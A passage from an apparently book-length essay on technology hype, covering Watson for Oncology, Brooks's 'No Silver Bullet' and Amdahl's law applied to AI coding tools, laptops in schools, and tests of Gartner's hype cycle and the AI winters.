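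Experienced engineers at the large networks knew the claim was wrong by the late 1990s but said nothing in public. When Odlyzko asked them why in 2010, some cited loyalty to a small profession. Managers at one provider, Genuity, had feared that a lower figure would make people suspect the company of losing market share. The claim also helped in budget disputes, because expansion plans get little scrutiny when traffic is thought to be growing explosively. At the end of 2000 Odlyzko had to explain the true rate to the managers of AT&T's own internet service, who had been telling customers that traffic was growing tenfold a year. Many of those present seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's traffic was growing about fourfold a year and its market share was therefore rising quickly.

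### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson computer beat the best human player of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM presented the win as the start of a technological revolution, according to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), and soon chose cancer as a target. Early press coverage was excited, and Scientific American's *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson* was typical.

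The quiz demonstration gave doctors the wrong idea of the product, because a quiz question has one known answer while a cancer patient often has several defensible treatments. Advisory Board (2021), a health care research company, summarises Lohr's account of how oncologists at the University of North Carolina who had seen the quiz "assumed it was an answer machine". IBM's engineers were frustrated by how messy and incomplete the genetic data were, and the two groups talked past each other for about a year.

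IBM began selling Watson for Oncology around 2014 and charged between $200 and $1,000 per patient for its Watson products. A sales representative said that it could find "even new approaches" to cancer care. In 2017 reporters from the medical news site STAT found that the recommendations came entirely from a couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering. Scientific American republished their investigation as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. The doctors entered the treatments they preferred for each kind of patient, even where the evidence was thin. The software searched the medical literature only for articles to accompany the recommendations, and it did not learn from whether patients lived or died. After nearly six years the doctors had trained it on seven types of cancer, and when the guidelines for one kind of lung cancer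 changed within a week, they had to enter new papers and cases by hand.

Customers did not always understand this. A doctor at a Florida hospital told patients that Watson offered "a worldwide consultation".

IBM had run no clinical trial of Watson and instead offered studies of how often it agreed with doctors as evidence. IBM publicised an agreement rate of 96% for lung cancer at a hospital in Bangalore. A Danish hospital found a rate of about 33%, did not publish the result and did not buy the system. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and Multidisciplinary Teams in Colorectal Cancer* reported 67% agreement among 175 patients, ranging from 88% for the earliest stage to 47% for the most advanced, where doctors probably need the most help. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies with 2,463 patients.

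More studies comparing Watson's advice with doctors' decisions could not have shown that it helped anyone, because doctors learn nothing new when it always agrees with them, and the studies can't show who was right when it disagrees. Watson may well have been useful where there were no specialists to agree with. At a hospital in Mongolia with no oncologists, generalists followed its advice nearly every time. Patients there may have gained more than patients anywhere else, but nobody measured whether they did.

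The most expensive failure was at MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Houston, which worked with IBM on its own adviser. The centre spent more than three years and about $60 million on the project before cancelling it in 2017. The project's leader, Lynda Chin, said the software had trouble with the abbreviations and errors in medical records. She also called it a showstopper that no network of hospitals existed to supply data on enough patients.

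In a 2019 reply to critics in The ASCO Post's *Confronting the Criticisms Facing Watson for Oncology*, Nathan Levitan of IBM said that the product was meant to support oncologists' decisions and leave the choice to them. This was a much smaller claim than IBM had first made. In January 2022 the investment firm Francisco Partners (2022) announced that it would buy health data and software from Watson Health, but it did not name Watson for Oncology among the products. The price was reportedly above $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). IBM had spent about $4 billion on the companies it bought to build the business, according to Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*.

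### What firms gain from fashion

Buyers have their own reasons to go along with promoters. Wang (2010) studied 109 large companies over a decade and found that those named in the press alongside fashionable information technologies performed no better than others, but had better reputations and paid their executives more. Companies that spent money on the technologies did worse at first and better later, which fits the idea that complementary investment takes time to produce benefits.

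MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* reports that a 1% rise in press mentions linking a company to fashionable technology went with a 0.52% rise in its score the next year in a list of America's most admired companies, even if the company had not invested in the technology. The article also reports a gain of 0.66 points on a ten-point scale for each $1 million invested, but this cannot hold for large sums, since about $14 million would take a company from the bottom of the scale to the top. The results are correlations, and well-run companies may simply attract both press coverage and admiration. Even so, an executive who announces a fashionable project seems to gain much of the benefit to reputation before anyone knows whether the project works.

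### Enforcement against false claims about AI

US authorities have taken action over allegedly false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC said the detector was 53% accurate in tests on general text. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. They alleged that he told investors AI completed the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines were doing them by hand.

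All of these claims described what a product did at the time, so investigators could check them. Forecasts are harder to prosecute. A prosecutor could test whether Nate's software was buying shoes in 2021, but nobody could have proved in 2011 that Watson would not transform medicine. Enforcement therefore probably encourages careful promoters to make vaguer, longer-term promises.

### When a shared promise helps

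Some people defend high expectations as a way to coordinate suppliers and users who would otherwise wait for each other. The semiconductor industry is the best example. Chipmakers already treated Moore's prediction as a timetable, and from 1992 their American trade association turned it into detailed roadmaps, which became international later in the decade and continued until 2016. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals, wafers and testing equipment at the same time, usually from different companies, and none of them wants to pay for its part if the others will be late. The roadmaps listed what each part of the industry would have to achieve and by when, with red marking the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

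Odlyzko gives the traffic claim a little of the same credit, because in the mid-1990s, while it was still true, it pushed equipment makers and local telephone companies to work faster. He thinks the true growth rate would have worked just as well after that, since a network that doubles every year already makes the old planning methods useless.

The defence depends on what people build in response. The roadmap's readers made complementary products, so each company's investment made the others' safer. The fibre companies responded to the traffic claim by building competing networks along the same routes, and each new network reduced the value of the others. The defence also depends on whether promoters disclose what is missing. Chipmakers could see the roadmap's red entries and fund work on them. Watson for Oncology needed hospitals to pool their patient records, but IBM was telling them that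 the product was ready, which gave them little reason to start.

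## Silver-bullet thinking and the parts a tool does not reach

Silver-bullet thinking is expecting one tool alone to solve a problem that has many causes. People can make this mistake even when nobody exaggerates what the tool does, because they misjudge the parts of the problem it doesn't address. Even if Watson for Oncology had always given good advice, hospitals would still have had incomplete records, too few specialists and drugs that often fail.

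### Brooks's argument

In folklore, a silver bullet kills a werewolf. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the writing of IBM's main operating system in the 1960s, thought software projects resembled werewolves because they look harmless and then turn into monsters. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986) he predicted that no single development in technology or management would by itself make programmers ten times as productive within a decade. His argument has four steps:

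1. Building software involves essential difficulties, which lie in working out what the program must do and how its parts fit together, and accidental ones, which lie in expressing that design in code and getting it to run.
2. The tools that had helped programmers most had removed accidental difficulties, and so would most of the tools then on offer.
3. By 1986 accidental difficulties took up less than nine tenths of the effort.
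4. A tool that removed every accidental difficulty would therefore leave more than a tenth of the work, so the gain would be less than tenfold.

Brooks took the terms "essential" and "accidental" from Aristotle, and by "accidental" he meant incidental. In a payroll program, working out how overtime, pensions and tax rules interact is an essential difficulty, because somebody has to do it whatever programming language the team uses. Typing errors and slow computers are accidental difficulties.

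Fred Brooks gave four reasons why the essential part of building software would stay hard. A bigger program has more distinct parts, not more copies of the same ones. Programs have to fit rules and systems that other people designed, often arbitrarily. Users keep asking for changes, especially to programs they like. And no single drawing can show a program's structure the way a floor plan shows a building's.

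He supported the second step with historical evidence. Most observers credited high-level languages, which spare programmers from writing the machine's own instructions, with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Brooks thought later languages would bring smaller gains because the first ones had already removed the worst difficulties. He then went through the candidate silver bullets of 1986, including artificial intelligence and methods for proving that a program is correct. He pointed out that even a perfect proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and that writing the specification is the hardest part of building software.

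Brooks expected many innovations together to eventually bring a tenfold gain, and he recommended several that reduce essential work. The most radical was buying a program instead of writing one, since the buyer skips the design as well as the coding.

### The arithmetic of a partial tool

Brooks's last step is a case of a general formula that engineers call Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about parallel computers in 1967. Suppose a tool touches a share p of the work and makes that share s times faster. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the untouched work still takes 1 − p and the rest now takes p/s, so

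overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

In a ten-week software project with three weeks of coding, p is 0.3. If coding becomes three times faster, it takes one week and the project takes eight, a speed-up of 10/8, or 1.25. Even if coding took no time, seven weeks would remain, so faster coding alone cannot speed up the project by more than 10/7, or 1.43.

Estimates of p, here the share of working time that developers spend coding, vary widely. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers estimated that they spent 29% of their week writing code, while *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of developers at Microsoft, put the figure at about 11%. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) cites an estimate of over 60%, which counts debugging and tidying existing code as coding. Adding the time the 21 developers spent debugging and running tests raises their share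 from 29% to 53%.

| Share of the work the tool touches | Speed-up if that share becomes three times faster | Speed-up if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.08 | 1.12 |
| 30% | 1.25 | 1.43 |
| 53% | 1.55 | 2.13 |
| 90% | 2.50 | 10.00 |

A tool that makes half the work three times faster saves more time overall than one that does 30% of the work instantly. Buyers who compare tools by their speed on the tasks each one handles will often choose the wrong one.

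### Brooks's reassessment and the objections

Brooks returned to the subject nine years later in *"No Silver Bullet" Refired*. He called the accidental share of the work a question of fact and, without measurements, gave his opinion that it was about half or less. At one half, a tool that removed all accidental work would double productivity. None of his critics had put the share as high as nine tenths, and he kept his conclusion. If anything, he thought he had been too hopeful. The consultant Tom DeMarco told Brooks he had seen no organisation gain tenfold in ten years, even from all the new techniques together.

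The computer scientist David Harel complained that Brooks judged each tool in isolation and allowed it only ten years. Brooks answered that promoters had presented the tools one at a time and that he could not recall any who said the benefits would take more than a decade. This is a fair response to the promoters' claims, but many tools together could still bring large gains over forty years.

Luu, in *Against essential and accidental complexity*, written around 2020, argues that nobody can know in advance what share of programming work is accidental. Programmers do not attempt jobs that their tools make absurdly laborious, so those jobs are missing from any account of how they spend their time. Luu describes a query on performance data that used about a year of processor time and finished in minutes, which nobody would have considered running in 1986. He also thinks Brooks dismissed types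 of tools that kept improving. When Microsoft was building Windows 2000, a team of 5,000 could merge only about 100 changes on a good day, and Luu estimates that better tools and faster machines could have sped this work up at least tenfold.

These examples are stronger evidence against the twofold limit than against Brooks's prediction, because most of them involve several tools or more than a decade. They also show why the formula can mislead, since it leaves out changes in the work people do after the tool arrives.

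Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, had already raised this objection with measurements from a 1,024-processor computer at Sandia National Laboratories. In three engineering problems, between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run one step at a time, so Amdahl's formula allowed speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson's team achieved more than 1,000. People with a more powerful computer usually solve a larger problem, such as a simulation with a finer grid, and the processors could share nearly all the extra work.

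Suppose the software team does the same and still spends ten weeks on its project. Its three weeks of coding now produce what used to take nine weeks, so the whole project would have taken 16 weeks with the old tools. The speed-up is therefore 1.6, not 1.25. But this figure counts the extra code at the time it would once have taken to write, so, like social saving, it overstates the benefit if nobody would have thought the code worth that much time. It is also correct only if three times as much code needs no extra design, review or testing, which is rarely true of software, though it was nearly true of Sandia's simulations.

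The formula also misleads when p grows. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in chip design, calculates that if a fifth of the work becomes 20 times faster, the whole becomes only 1.235 times faster, but notes that this result changes once AI agents also help with specification and debugging. *The Specification Paradox* (2026) applies Brooks's distinction to generative AI and argues that the essential difficulties remain. However, an agent that turns a vague request into a working program has made many of the design decisions that Brooks counted as essential.

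Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models what limits this spread. A person has to make the decisions that an agent cannot guess and then check the results, so human effort grows in proportion to the size of the task, although better agents reduce the effort needed per unit of work. Liang also considers what would happen if the assumptions behind this result failed. One assumption is that checking takes human effort, which is no longer true when automatic tests can check code or a computer can check a proof. So far, the human stages limit how much software is released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found that AI tools raised the number of code changes developers recorded by 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%.

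Automating one task can also improve the quality of the others, a gain the formula would miss because it counts only hours. Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, study work in which the quality of each task affects the value of all the others. When a machine takes over one task, a worker can spend longer on the rest and do them better. The Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent* gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling and prepares better for a difficult negotiation.

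### Film, computers and laptops in schools

Thomas Edison said in July 1913 that books would soon be obsolete in American public schools and that the school system would change completely within ten years. In 1922 he estimated that textbooks were about 2% efficient and thought that film could reach 100%. In February 1925, after the ten years had passed, he admitted that educators had not responded and predicted that textbooks would be obsolete as the main means of teaching in another ten years. *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces these remarks to the original interviews.

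Edison had a large financial stake in film, as *Edison touts educational films in The New York Times* points out. In 1911 he planned to rent films to schools for $8 a week, and remarked that nobody could hire much of a teacher for that. Gaycken (2012), a film historian, notes that Edison's prediction that film would be a classroom aid sometimes grew into a claim that it would replace textbooks. Edison was partly responsible, since he said in a 1912 interview that he meant to do away with schoolbooks. A film could show a class a distant country better than a book could, but it could not answer a question or notice that a pupil was lost.

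The education historian Larry Cuban found that radio, television and computers followed a similar course. *Computers Meet Classroom* reports that the share of American schools with computers rose from 18% in 1981 to 98% in 1991. But students who used the computers did so for little more than an hour a week, about 4% of teaching time. Even if an hour at a computer had taught as much as three ordinary hours, those students would have learned only 8% more.

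People usually blamed the limited use of computers in schools on a lack of money, training or willing teachers. Cuban thought these explanations superficial. He pointed to the division of schools into age groups, which shapes how teachers work, and to the common belief that teaching depends on a relationship between teacher and student. Teachers mostly kept to this arrangement and adapted computers to fit it.

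Classroom computer use was once low even in Silicon Valley. Cuban, Kirkpatrick and Peck (2001) interviewed staff and students at two high schools there for *High Access and Low Use of Technologies in High School Classrooms*. In his book on the area's schools, quoted in Metro Silicon Valley, Cuban reported that well over half of the teachers did not use computers in class and that fewer than 10% of those who did were serious users. He has since written that laptops and tablets are now a normal part of lessons, but that their effect on learning remains largely unknown.

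The best evidence on what computers do by themselves comes from Peru. One Laptop per Child, which Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab launched in 2005, designed a cheap, sturdy laptop for children in poor countries. Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues (2017), in *Technology and Child Development*, studied 318 rural Peruvian primary schools after 15 months. The schools that received laptops were chosen at random, so later differences between them and the other schools probably came from the laptops. The programme raised the number of computers per student from 0.12 to 1.18. Children used computers much more, at school and at home, but their maths and language scores did not improve. There was some evidence of gains in general cognitive skills.

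Defenders of the programme could reasonably have asked for a study longer than fifteen months. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the long run*, therefore used ten years of records from 531 schools and found no significant effect on schools' academic results. Students from the laptop schools were no more likely to finish primary or secondary school or to enrol at university, and there was some evidence that fewer moved up a grade on time. They did become better at using computers. Their teachers had received some training but made little use of the technology in lessons.

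The trial tested laptops in schools that changed little else, so it does not prove that computers cannot help children learn. The Cato Institute's *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* notes that gains in other developing countries often came from structured programmes, such as after-school sessions that combined extra teaching time with guided learning. Some of those gains may have come from the extra hours alone.

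### Why the belief keeps returning

Education Week (1985) reported on a search of fifty years of an index to education articles. The number of articles on radio, film, television and programmed instruction rose and fell in waves of four to eight years, as one cure-all replaced another.

A single tool is easy to sell because the seller can demonstrate it, and easy to buy because it has a price and a delivery date. A minister can count laptops at the end of the year, whereas better teaching takes much longer and is harder to show to voters. Brooks saw the same problem in software. Object-oriented programming, a way of building programs from reusable parts, required expensive retraining at the start and brought most of its benefits in later projects. He thought few managers had the courage to accept this.

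Buying a tool can also let an institution avoid a harder change. According to EduTech Debate, President Lyndon Johnson lamented in the 1960s that the world had too few teachers and proposed educational television as an answer. Training more teachers would have addressed the shortage directly, but slowly and at great expense.

Failures do little to weaken the belief in silver bullets, partly because people blame a tool's users instead of its promoters. In an interview, Cuban and Jandrić discuss a cycle in which reformers make extravagant claims for a device, researchers find that teachers make little use of it, and people then blame the teachers. The next promoter can then present the last failure as a problem with teachers. Justin Reich, an education researcher at MIT, reviews a century of such tools in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *Why AI Might Not Change Education Much at All* (2026).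 He finds that the gains are usually modest and go mostly to affluent schools, which can probably better afford the other changes a tool needs.

### Single tools that worked almost alone

Some tools have solved most of a problem with little help. In 1954 American researchers tested Jonas Salk's polio vaccine in a trial that, like Peru's, was randomised. About 200,000 schoolchildren received the vaccine and about 200,000 received a placebo. Of the vaccinated children, 28 in every 100,000 got polio, compared with 71 in every 100,000 of those given the placebo. The United States licensed the vaccine the next year, and annual cases fell from about 58,000 in the 1952 epidemic to under 1,000 in 1962.

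Many of those children were vaccinated at school, where film had made so little difference. The vaccine worked there without any change in teaching, because polio has one cause, a virus, and the vaccine prepares the body to fight it whatever the quality of the school. How well a child reads depends on the teacher, the home, attendance and much else, and a laptop changes few of these.

In the formula, p was close to 1. Computing has had such cases too. By the same arithmetic, a fivefold gain from high-level languages means that they affected at least four fifths of the work, and Gustafson's tool affected more than 99% of it. Brooks himself used medicine to argue against magic, writing that doctors learned from the germ theory of disease that progress would come step by step, through constant attention to cleanliness. He was right about most diseases, but knowing the cause also allowed researchers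 to look for vaccines.

Even a vaccine needs people to deliver it. Edward Jenner tested vaccination against smallpox in 1796, but the World Health Organization did not declare the disease eradicated until 1980. Eradication required teams to find each outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, and a vaccine that survived tropical heat. Smallpox was an unusually good target because it had no animal host and its rash made cases easy to recognise. Measles vaccine has existed since 1963 and protects nearly everyone who receives two doses, yet measles killed more than 100,000 people in 2023, most of them young children whom vaccination programmes had not reached.

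## Does the hype cycle describe what happens?

Expectations of new technologies often rise and collapse as the hype cycle describes, but they recover less often than it implies. The hype cycle is a curve that the technology research and advisory firm Gartner has drawn since 1995. It shows expectations rising to a peak, collapsing, and then recovering to a plateau of real use. Edison's classroom films and Watson for Oncology both went from high hopes to disappointment, and according to the curve, recovery should come next. Gartner's clients use the curve to decide what to buy and when, as do technology vendors and investors.

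### From Fosdick's graph to Gartner's chart

The idea predates the hype cycle chart. In 1992 Howard Fosdick published a graph in a trade magazine for corporate computing managers. It showed publicity for a new technology peaking well before the technology became useful to them. The technology writer David Gerard points out that Fosdick admitted he had not quantified this pattern. Fosdick wanted to help readers tell technologies that would succeed from those that would fail, and did not assume that any given technology would get past its "hype phase".

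Jackie Fenn of Gartner adapted the graph and the phrase for a 1995 report called "When to Leap on the Hype Cycle". Her names for the stages draw partly on *The Pilgrim's Progress*, whose hero sinks into the Slough of Despond but still reaches the Celestial City. She meant to publish the chart only once, but clients kept asking for an update. In 1999 a colleague used it to predict the crash in internet companies, which Fenn regards as validation of the chart. By 2025 Gartner was offering more than 130 charts a year, drawn from about 2,000 technologies and methods (Gartner, 2025).

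Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, describe five phases:

1. **Technology trigger.** A breakthrough, demonstration or press release attracts publicity, usually before anyone has a usable product.
2. **Peak of inflated expectations.** Start-ups crowd in and the press is excited, but the first products are expensive and hard to use, and almost nobody has adopted them.
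3. **Trough of disillusionment.** Early trials fail in public, journalists lose interest, and many vendors merge or go out of business.
4. **Slope of enlightenment.** Better products appear and firms learn what the technology is good for. At the start of this phase, often far fewer than 5% of potential customers use it.
5. **Plateau of productivity.** Mainstream adoption begins, at about 30% of the target audience.

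A normal technology takes five to eight years to go through these phases, a fast one takes two to four years, and a "long-fuse" one takes a decade or two.

### Two curves in one line

The hype cycle's vertical axis has no units. Gartner labelled it "visibility" in 2003 and now says that it measures expectations. Linden and Fenn explain that media speculation drives the first part of the curve, while better performance and growing adoption drive most of the second. The line therefore joins a bell-shaped curve of attention to an S-shaped curve of maturity. Fosdick had drawn a separate line for usefulness, which Gartner left out.

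How the two curves overlap determines how deep the trough is and how long it lasts, but *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) finds that the existing literature describes this relationship only sketchily. A simple calculation shows why it matters. Suppose that attention and maturity could be put on one scale and added together, as Gartner's drawing implies, so that the height of the line in year t is

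100 × exp(−(t − 2)²/2) + 60/(1 + exp(−(t − m)))

The first term is attention, which peaks at 100 in year 2 and is close to zero by year 5. The second is maturity, which rises towards 60 and reaches half that level in year m. The table compares a technology that matures early (m = 3), one that matures late (m = 7) and one that never matures, for which the second term is zero.

| Year | Matures early | Matures late | Never matures |
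|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 116 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 57 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 57 | 16 | 0 |
| 10 | 60 | 57 | 0 |

The early technology hardly dips below its final level, so it has no real trough. The late one follows Gartner's curve. In year 4, a buyer who sees only the line can't tell the late success from the failure.

### How Gartner places a technology

Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where each technology belongs on the curve. Linden and Fenn say that the level of hype counts for more in the early phases and evidence of maturity for more in the later ones. In interviews, analysts have called the decision a "judgment call". They draw on adoption forecasts, talks with clients and vendors, and Google Trends. As many as 400 people may have a say in one chart.

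Two of the working rules they described affect any test that relies on Gartner's charts. First, analysts are not supposed to move a technology backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake. The charts will therefore rarely show a technology slipping, although analysts did move two kinds of AI service back in 2024. Second, one analyst said that a technology can now stay on a chart for three years at most. That is too short to show the full cycle of a technology that needs the normal five to eight years.

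### What a fair test needs

A fair test of the hype cycle starts with a list of technologies fixed in advance, because otherwise the tester tends to choose the ones people remember. It needs a measure of expectations that does not depend on Gartner's analysts, such as counts of news articles, and a separate measure of use, such as the share of firms that have adopted the technology. It also needs a rule for failure, such as a date after which a technology still in the trough counts as not having recovered. Without that rule, defenders of the model can always say that the recovery is still to come.

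Gartner allows so many exceptions to the hype cycle that almost any history is compatible with it. Linden and Fenn say that "fast-track" technologies such as text messaging skip the peak and the trough, that "phoenix" technologies such as AI go through them repeatedly, and that "ghost" technologies work but attract too few users. Others become obsolete before they reach the plateau. Technologies can also be judged failures too early. The ghosts of 2003 included video on demand, which is now an ordinary way to watch television.

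### What the tests found

Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, studied Gartner's charts for the energy and utilities sector from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared the charts with counts of news articles and web searches for three of these technologies: tidal power, solar panels, and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. They strongly criticised Gartner's method and urged the firm to base the curve on a mathematical model, so that analysts could place technologies on it by measurement. The test used measures of attention from outside Gartner, but three technologies are too few to show how often the curve fails.

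In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary models of a technology's life cycle, without assuming that these form Gartner's cycle.

In 2013, Harro van Lente, Charlotte Spitters and Alexander Peine compared the hype around internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that its patterns varied a great deal. How well a field coped with disappointment depended on how expectations about particular projects, the field and society at large affected each other. Three cases are too few to establish a typical pattern, but the variation among them casts doubt on the idea that every technology follows the same one.

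The venture capitalist Michael Mullany checked Gartner's past charts of emerging technologies for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). More than 200 technologies had appeared on the charts, over 50 of them in only one year. He found only a handful that Gartner had spotted early and that had moved through the phases roughly as drawn, including cloud computing, 3D printing and electronic ink. Speech recognition, which seemed almost ready on the 1995 chart, took decades longer.

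The Economist extended Mullany's work in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024), combining Gartner's placements with its own calculations. It estimated that perhaps a fifth of technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough do not rise again. If the technologies that recovered are the same ones that followed the full path, about half of all the technologies fell into the trough (0.2/0.4 = 0.5). Three in ten would have fallen and stayed down, and half would never have had a bust.

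These figures are rough. Some of the technologies in the trough in 2024 may still recover, which would lower the failure rate. But Gartner's charts include only technologies that its analysts thought worth watching, and the failure rate among all new technologies is probably higher. The two reviews also differ on particular cases. The Economist says that cloud computing rose without a bust and that home 3D printing never came back, whereas Mullany counts cloud computing and 3D printing among the few technologies that completed the cycle. They differ on 3D printing partly because they define it differently, as many factories now use 3D printers but few households do.

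Research on public mood gives some support to the first half of the curve. *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) cites earlier findings that social media sentiment broadly follows the curve, although the length and strength of each stage vary widely. But mood may change without a matching change in the technology. *Opinion formation dynamics* (2018) models a sudden collective loss of faith as the result of people influencing one another, without considering technical maturity. In *Mirage of maturity* (2026), Tomoya Akiyama, Yin Long and Yoshikuni Yoshida argue that social dynamics alone can produce the whole pattern, including the recovery. If they are right, a second rise in enthusiasm does not prove that a technology has matured, and only measuring its use can show whether it has.

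### Why recovery seems normal

The railways and the internet, the usual examples of the hype cycle, both recovered from a crash. People remember such cases because they still use the technology. Suppose that 100 technologies fall into the trough and 40 recover, as The Economist's estimate implies. If people later remember nine in ten of the successes and one in ten of the failures, they will recall 36 recoveries and six failures. Recovery will seem to follow a collapse 86% of the time, although the true rate is 40%.

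This survivorship problem makes the curve useful to anyone defending a failing technology. Gerard found that supporters of Bitcoin and blockchain, the shared digital ledger behind it, regularly cited the curve during slumps as evidence that success was coming. He objects that they have no evidence of a recovery during the trough.

Gartner's 2016 chart shows that a technology's position on the curve reveals little about how it will turn out. *Machine learning, blockchain reaching peak hype* (Bushell-Embling, 2016) reported that machine learning, the technique of training software on examples, had reached the peak and that blockchain was close behind. Ten years later, machine learning is the basis of nearly all commercial AI, while blockchain has found little use outside cryptocurrencies and related financial products.

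Gerard says that Gartner conceded in 2018 that a technology might fail before the plateau, but Linden and Fenn had already said so in 2003. Simpler accounts tend to omit this caveat. Gartner's 2025 page for the public describes a fall in interest followed by gradual innovation and "eventually" true understanding, but does not mention failure. A speaker in Gartner's *Understanding the Hype Cycle* is more careful, saying that a technology "might actually reach" the plateau.

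### The AI winters

Artificial intelligence is a hard case for both believers in the hype cycle and sceptics, because its funding and reputation collapsed twice and then recovered. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could. The following year a committee advising the US government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and funding for it largely ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British research council that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. Britain ended support for AI research at most of its universities, and the US Defense Department's research agency also cut its AI spending. Researchers later called such periods of reduced funding AI winters.

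The second boom came in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation used one to check customers' orders and saved tens of millions of dollars. Other companies followed, and many bought specialised computers to run their systems. By the end of the decade, cheaper ordinary computers could do the same job, and the market for the specialised ones collapsed. Companies also found that the systems failed on cases their rules did not cover and that updating the rules was expensive, much as IBM later found with Watson for Oncology. In 2003, Linden and Fenn listed expert systems among the technologies that had shrunk to niche uses.

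The revival came from neural networks, which learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They had already been through a boom and bust. Frank Rosenblatt's early network, the perceptron, excited the press in 1958, and a critical book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert helped put researchers off the approach after 1969. In 2012 a neural network won an image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Its designers had over a million labelled photographs and graphics chips made for video games, neither of which was available in the 1980s. Today's generative AI also runs on neural networks.

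Whether this history fits Gartner's curve depends on what counts as the technology. AI as a whole recovered, but it took far longer than the two decades that Gartner allows for its slowest technologies. Neural networks also recovered, after more than forty years, but expert systems did not. In 1988, an investor who kept money in a maker of expert-system computers because they expected AI to recover was right about the field but probably lost the money. The recovery came mostly from a rival method, so it is weak evidence for staying with a failing product.

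The same history gives sceptics reason for caution. Lighthill and the translation committee were largely right about the programs of their day, but machine translation is now routine. Software agents have also come back. Around 2001, supporters of the semantic web hoped that agents would run errands for people by reading web pages marked up for machines. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* calls this effort a forgotten wave of AI. Few such agents appeared, and Linden and Fenn classed "intelligent agents" as a phoenix technology in 2003. Agents built on language models now write software and browse the web.

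### Generative AI on the chart

Gartner put generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations in 2023. eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough of Disillusionment* (2025) reported in July that it was on its way down, while the trade site TMCnet described it as already in the trough on that year's chart. TMCnet attributed this to cost, complexity and inconsistent returns, and reported that organisations had spent a median of $1.9 million on each generative AI project and that many were dissatisfied. These reports are useful evidence about the mood of the large companies that Gartner advises, but the technology's position on the curve doesn't help predict whether their projects will eventually pay off.

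In the most recent summary of its AI chart, Gartner refers to the rapid adoption of the most advanced models and of AI agents, and advises companies to control the systems and their costs, neither of which suggests a technology in decline.

Adoption figures are also hard to reconcile with a trough. By Linden and Fenn's yardsticks, well under 5% of potential users have adopted a technology when it leaves the trough, and about 30% have when it reaches the plateau. In August 2024 The Economist quoted a Census Bureau finding that 5.1% of American companies used AI to produce goods and services. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), the bureau's figure for businesses using AI had reached a quarter. The figures cover all kinds of AI and may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that companies were adopting AI quickly while Gartner's clients were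 complaining about it. The Economist estimates that about 40% of technologies in the trough recover, and the adoption figures make generative AI's chances look better than that.

### The curve as a prompt for buyers

Fenn has described the original chart as an "adopter beware" message. Linden and Fenn conclude from it that companies should neither buy a technology because it is fashionable nor dismiss it because it has gone out of fashion. This advice holds up even if few technologies go through the full cycle. On The Economist's figures, a company that ignored every technology in the trough would miss the four in ten that recover.

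Gartner also asks clients how much risk they can bear. "Type A" companies adopt early and accept failures, "Type B" companies are moderate, and "Type C" companies wait. Gartner tells moderate companies to insist on a sound cost-benefit analysis before they invest. This is sensible advice, and a manager under pressure to join a rush may find the well-known chart helpful in arguing for delay.

The chart does more harm when buyers treat it as a forecast. One analyst recalled large American banks allocating their innovation budgets partly based on the charts. Another had a client who bought a technology early because Gartner expected it to move quickly, then could not deploy it when it stalled. Linden and Fenn themselves recommended other methods for deciding which technologies a company should prioritize, such as scorecards that rate projects against each other.

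Fosdick's original advice was to look for adopters who could say from experience that "it works, because it worked for us". That advice is more useful to a buyer than a technology's position on the curve. A buyer can ask a vendor for the names of such customers at any stage of the cycle and call them.

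## How expectations turn into investment manias

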